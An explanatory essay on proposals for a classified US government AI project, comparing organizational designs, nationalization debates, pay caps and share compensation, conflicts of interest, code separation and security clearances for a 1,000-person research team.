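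The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, so its tests could find dangers that a company would miss, but it could also classify what it found. If its testers discovered that a new model could break into a system that the NSA itself was secretly exploiting, they might not be able to tell the developer's engineers exactly what to fix. The company would need a few cleared people who understood both the finding and the training process well enough to change the training in response.

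## Designs for a classified AI project, tested on pay, shares, management and security

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. His essay "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, helped make an AI Manhattan Project a serious topic in the industry. No such project is publicly known, but several people have worked out how parts of one might operate.

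### What the proposals say about organization

Aschenbrenner thinks the government could put AI researchers on the military payroll but probably won't. He expects a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. The leading developers would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and Congress would supply trillions of dollars. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He leaves the details of the arrangement for later.

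For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris of the company Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and data center builders. Most of the energy and security experts they asked doubted that the government could run a classified AI project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore have the AI companies do the technical work and put the Energy Department in overall charge, perhaps through a consortium of FFRDCs. Government officials would only supervise the project and closely check security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

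Harris and Harris also doubt that Congress would pay for everything. The largest cloud companies' planned infrastructure spending for 2025, about $300 billion, was almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They want private investors to keep financing better models in return for the profits from any model the project knows it can sell securely. The government would fund security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to support. Their argument for urgency is weaker than their work on organization. They write that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer, but they rely heavily on unnamed insiders.

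*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of companies and countries that would also include allied governments. It would start with a pilot project, expand if that went well and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Members would train the largest models at heavily guarded sites, and access to advanced chips would give them a reason to join. Including allies could ease the staffing problem that citizenship rules create. But the governments would have to agree on whom to trust, as they did at Los Alamos, where the British team included Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

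A government that centralized the work would need ways to stop it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether to start such a project. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and those with safety concerns could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue their case. These measures would protect researchers better than most employers do, and the board would take the most important research decisions away from the developer's executives.

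The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes something much more modest, an FFRDC under the Commerce Department that would test AI models, develop standards and advise on export controls. It would not train frontier models in secret. The federation estimates that setting up such a center takes 12 to 18 months, based partly on a cybersecurity center that took about 17 months from the first notice to the contract.

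The federation hopes to attract researchers with important problems and the freedom to publish. It reports that new PhDs at AI companies often get twice the pay limit for most federal workers, and that senior researchers get at least five times the limit. If it means the General Schedule limit of $195,200, those amounts are about $390,000 and at least $976,000. As a guide to the laboratory's full size, it cites an existing center with roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or $186,000 per person for all expenses, including equipment. A laboratory on that budget could hire people who wanted to leave industry, but it could not match their pay. A secret training project could not offer the freedom to publish to make up for lower pay.

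### Public ownership and its opponents

Some people in the industry think the government may go further and take over the developers. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" them (Fortune, 2026). Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman has said building AI as capable as humans might be better as a government project, though he did not think this likely on the current path.

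Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the companies without paying their owners. He wrote this after readers took his original call for nationalization as a plan for a bailout. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, which is a serious obstacle. At its listing price, Anthropic alone was worth well over half of a year's federal discretionary spending. Taking it without payment would also wipe out its employees' shares, so the government would be asking people to work on a secret project just after confiscating most of their wealth.

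Ackerman would rely on the Defense Production Act. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the president can use it to make companies accept contracts needed for national defense and to control the distribution of scarce materials. The government might take so many chips that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The act's power over contracts also excludes employment contracts, so a president could perhaps order Anthropic to do secret work but could not use the act to make its researchers stay.

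In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both companies had given up their founding promises for the sake of investors. They proposed nationalizing the companies if the markets rejected them. Anthropic's record listing came three months later, so the market has not rejected it so far.

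Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) opposes the plan but lists two recent precedents from the Trump administration: a stake of roughly 10 percent in Intel and a "golden share" that gives Washington unusual power over U.S. Steel. If the AI companies paid the tax by issuing new shares, an employee's holding would lose about half its value. The plan would also take away private management's independence, and it would not make the model weights harder to steal.

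Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects outright government ownership and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes or profit-sharing. He expects officials to start choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and he prefers broad taxes or general regulation. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, called Senator Sanders's plan for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). These objections apply less to an ordinary contract that a developer can refuse. But the government could gain control gradually, without buying shares, by stationing inspectors in a company's offices, choosing some of its directors and requiring permission for large training runs. Staff would keep their pay and shares, but executives would lose authority.

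Other opponents worry about the AI itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. Barnett and Scher judge that a national project would lower the risk of misuse but carry a high risk of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over the AI. They want countries to build the means to halt frontier development together. Nobody can test these judgments in advance, but if they are right, a project that recruited excellent researchers and kept every secret could still end in disaster.

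### Three designs

These proposals don't describe the job in enough detail for a researcher to decide whether to join. The table compares three possible employers: a cleared subsidiary of a developer, a developer that runs a government-owned site, and a new nonprofit center. It assumes that the contract reimburses costs and that the government forbids the sale of the model.

| | Cleared subsidiary | Developer at a government site | New nonprofit center |
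|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff? | The subsidiary | The developer's operating unit | The center |
| Who pays above the cap? | The parent, mostly in shares | The parent, mostly in shares; the fee would cover little | The center, in cash it probably lacks |
| What are the shares worth? | What the parent's commercial business supports | The same, but staff could lose unvested shares if the operator changed | It has none |
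| Who directs research? | Company managers, within the contract | The agency sets the goals and approves many decisions | The center's managers, within the sponsor's purpose |
| Whom do clearances exclude? | Nearly all non-citizens, and executives without program access | The same people; a weapons laboratory would also require Energy Department clearances | Nearly all non-citizens |
| Who owns the weights? | Perhaps the developer, with broad government rights | Probably the government | Probably the government, or the center with broad government rights |

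Researchers could move to a **cleared subsidiary** of the developer and keep earning the parent's shares. Those shares would hold their value as long as the parent could improve and sell its other models, but would lose much of it if the government banned the sale of the parent's best model or if the best researchers moved to the secret team. A team of 1,000 would be almost a fifth of Anthropic's workforce and could include most of the people who train its models.

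In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects companies to sell civilian versions later, and he points out that Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. But aircraft stay useful for decades, while competitors can overtake an AI model within months. Investors would therefore pay little for the right to sell a secret model several years later.

Ownership of the weights would be hard to settle. Under ordinary defense contracts, a company usually keeps ownership of the software it writes, and the government gets wider rights to use and share that software if it paid more of the cost. If the subsidiary started with Anthropic's commercial model and trained it further with government money, Anthropic and the government would both have paid for the same weights. Anthropic would want a promise that the government would not give them to a competitor. Legal ownership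 might not be worth much, because the company could not take the classified weights out of the secure rooms.

**A developer at a government-owned site.** The government could provide the guarded buildings, isolated networks and power supply, and the developer could supply the researchers. Honeywell's subsidiary runs Sandia in roughly this way, so the legal form exists. Harris and Harris think the project needs a new data center because the teams they know of studying the question have so far found that nobody can retrofit an existing one to the required level of security. A developer might welcome federal money to build one.

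The developer's executives would be much less happy about the Energy Department's usual supervision and the risk of losing the contract. Most staff normally stay when a laboratory changes operators. If Anthropic ran the site and lost the contract to OpenAI, its researchers could stay with the model or keep earning their Anthropic shares, but not both. The government could also give the new operator the model's weights, so a developer might spend years building a model for its biggest competitor.

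A new nonprofit center could spend years on problems with no commercial use without shareholders objecting. But it would have nothing to offer recruits in place of the unvested shares they gave up. It would also have to hire experienced managers, build or rent a very large computing cluster and wait for clearances before it could train any classified models.

AI companies could lend the center researchers, as AT&T lent managers to Sandia. The researchers would stay on their employers' payrolls and continue to earn shares. This would solve the pay problem but weaken the center's independence, because people with a stake in the companies would do its most important work.

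### The payroll for 1,000 people

The next table illustrates what a team of 1,000 might be paid. It multiplies the pay of the researcher in the earlier example, $500,000 in salary and $2.5 million in shares, by 1,000, which is probably too high for a team that also includes ordinary engineers. The last column instead uses Anthropic's average cost per employee, $1.3 million, which is probably too low for a team of specialists. Both estimates use the unofficial 2026 compensation cap of $695,000.

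| Yearly cost of 1,000 people | Each paid like the researcher | Each at Anthropic's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay | $3 billion | About $1.3 billion |
| Government reimburses, if the shares are options | $500 million | About $460 million |
| Government reimburses, if the shares are stock grants | Up to $695 million | Up to $695 million |
| Left to the employer | $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion | About $600 million to $830 million |

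Anthropic could afford even the higher sum. It would be 5 to 6 percent of annual revenue at the company's average rate for the first nine months of 2026, and the company would pay nearly all of it in shares. Giving the team $2.5 billion of stock a year would dilute the other owners by about 0.2 percent a year at the listing valuation. Losing the team's commercial work would cost those owners more. If it cut the company's value by 1 percent, they would lose $11 billion.

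At a government site, a fee as large as the one at Los Alamos would cover less than 3 percent of the higher shortfall, so here too the parent's shares would have to cover the rest.

A nonprofit would have to spend $3 billion a year in cash to match the researcher's full pay for 1,000 people, and it would owe another $420 million in tax on salaries above $1 million. If the government reimbursed $695 million, it would still need about $2.7 billion a year from other sources. IDA's entire 2024 surplus would cover less than 1 percent of that.

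### Ways to cover the gap

A fixed-price contract would usually avoid the cap, and it would work well if a small team adapted an existing model. Training a new model would be riskier for the developer. If it priced the job at 12 months and 1,000 people took 18, pay for the extra six months alone would cost it $1.5 billion. Milestone payments would reduce this risk if the government paid for useful research even when the final model fell short.

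**Retention bonuses.** Any of the three employers could promise cash to people who stayed. The researcher's $500,000 salary leaves $195,000 under the cap. Her employer could set that amount aside each year and pay her $780,000 after four years, all of it reimbursable if auditors agreed. In exchange, she would give up $10 million in shares. Replacing those shares with cash for 1,000 people would cost $10 billion over four years. A smaller bonus might still persuade someone to finish a project, especially if her earlier shares had already vested.

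Parent-company shares are the cheapest remedy because investors already value the parent's commercial business. A company created only for the secret project could not offer shares backed by such a business. Suppose the project cost $10 billion a year and earned the highest fee allowed for research, 15 percent, or $1.5 billion. If investors valued the company at 15 times its fee, it would be worth $22.5 billion. Giving staff $2.5 billion of stock every year would hand over 11 percent of that value annually, diluting the shares faster than the company could grow.

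**An exception by statute.** The existing exception to the cap is probably too narrow to cover 1,000 people, but Congress could set a separate limit for the project. If that limit were $1.5 million per person, the government would reimburse up to half of the $3 billion payroll. Congress would also have to change the rule on stock options if it wanted the government to pay for them. A nonprofit would need such a law more than a developer would.

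Harris and Harris also want "no-year" funding, which lets a project keep unspent money beyond the fiscal year. Congress seldom grants it because doing so gives up some control over the budget. No-year funding would make long-term retention promises more credible in any design, because a center with yearly funding could not be sure of having the money to pay a bonus four years later.

### When shareholders do government research

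Company shares would create the same conflict of interest in a secret project as they do at an FFRDC. A researcher with $10 million of unvested Anthropic stock would lose $100,000 if the price fell by 1 percent. She would lose money by reporting a dangerous flaw that her team found in Anthropic's commercial models, and she might gain if the flaw were in OpenAI's. Even if she were honest, she could test her own company's models less thoroughly.

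A criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in decisions that affect their own investments. It generally does not cover a contractor's staff, so the contract would need its own rules on conflicts of interest.

The profit-sharing plan in Harris and Harris would make the conflict worse. Investors would earn money only from models that the project considered safe to sell. If staff held shares too, the people who knew the model best would profit from calling it safe. If several developers merged, dividing the profits among them would be another problem. Harris and Harris mention, as one option, a split based on each company's market value at the time of the merger, but warn that this could give the largest companies too much influence over their regulators.

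The project could give the final judgment to people without shares. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team and a group that monitors risks separately from the people managing them. A center like the proposed National AI Laboratory could also test the model while a developer trained it. Testing would be a better use of a nonprofit than recruiting 1,000 frontier researchers, since a few dozen well-paid testers would cost far less. The testers would need access to the secret model and some protection if they delayed it.

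Another option is to let the secret team exchange its company stock for a fund that holds shares in many industries. This would weaken the conflict, but staff would lose the chance of a very large gain if their company did well. Some would accept the trade after a successful listing, when they had more wealth to protect.

### Separating secret and commercial code

A secret team could keep importing the commercial team's improvements through hardware that lets files into its network but lets nothing out, though it would have to check the files for malware first. The two versions of the code would still diverge because the secret team would make changes that the commercial team never saw, and later commercial improvements might no longer work with the secret version.

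Reliance on AI for programming makes the separation harder. Insiders told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that AI already wrote up to half of their company's code, and they expected it to write 75 percent by the end of that year. A secret team would want the same help, so it would need up-to-date coding models running inside its own network. If it had to wait six months for each new model, it could fall behind the commercial researchers it was supposed to outperform.

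A researcher who returned from the secret team would remember which experiments had worked, even if the team's computers were isolated. She could reveal a classified result just by advising a commercial colleague not to bother with an idea. The developer could keep her away from similar work for a year or two, but that would waste much of her expertise and discourage people from volunteering.

A lot would depend on what the government classified. It could classify only its own data, the adapted weights and how it used the model, leaving general training methods unclassified. Researchers could then move between the teams with fewer restrictions, and the parent company would benefit from what they learned. But spies could steal those methods from the commercial side. Classifying the methods too would protect them better but make the subsidiary much less valuable to its parent. The contract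 would need to settle what is classified before the work started, because a developer would have little bargaining power once its researchers had made an important discovery.

### The people left outside

Clearances would divide a developer's staff by citizenship and background, which have little to do with ability. Suppose, as an illustration, that 40 percent of people with the right skills could not get a clearance. Filling 1,000 jobs would then require a pool of nearly 1,700 skilled people, and a single developer might not have that many. If it did not, the government would have to draw on several companies or accept a smaller team.

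Harris and Harris suggest using private background checks instead of official clearances, which they consider far too slow. Such checks could cover non-citizens but would not give anyone access to classified information. Private investigators also lack intelligence files, which would be a serious weakness in a project that expects foreign spies to apply.

A developer could keep people busy on commercial models while they waited for clearances, and those who failed the vetting would still have jobs and shares. A new nonprofit center would have to find unclassified work for staff who were waiting or ask them to stay in their old jobs until they were cleared. It might never hire a specialist it needed if she could not get a clearance.

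Many of the people who stayed outside the secret project would have helped build the model it started from, and a foreign government could try to recruit them for that knowledge. They would also have reason to leave if the most interesting research moved into the project and they could not join it. Anyone who joined a foreign competitor would take along what they had learned before the government decided to protect those methods.
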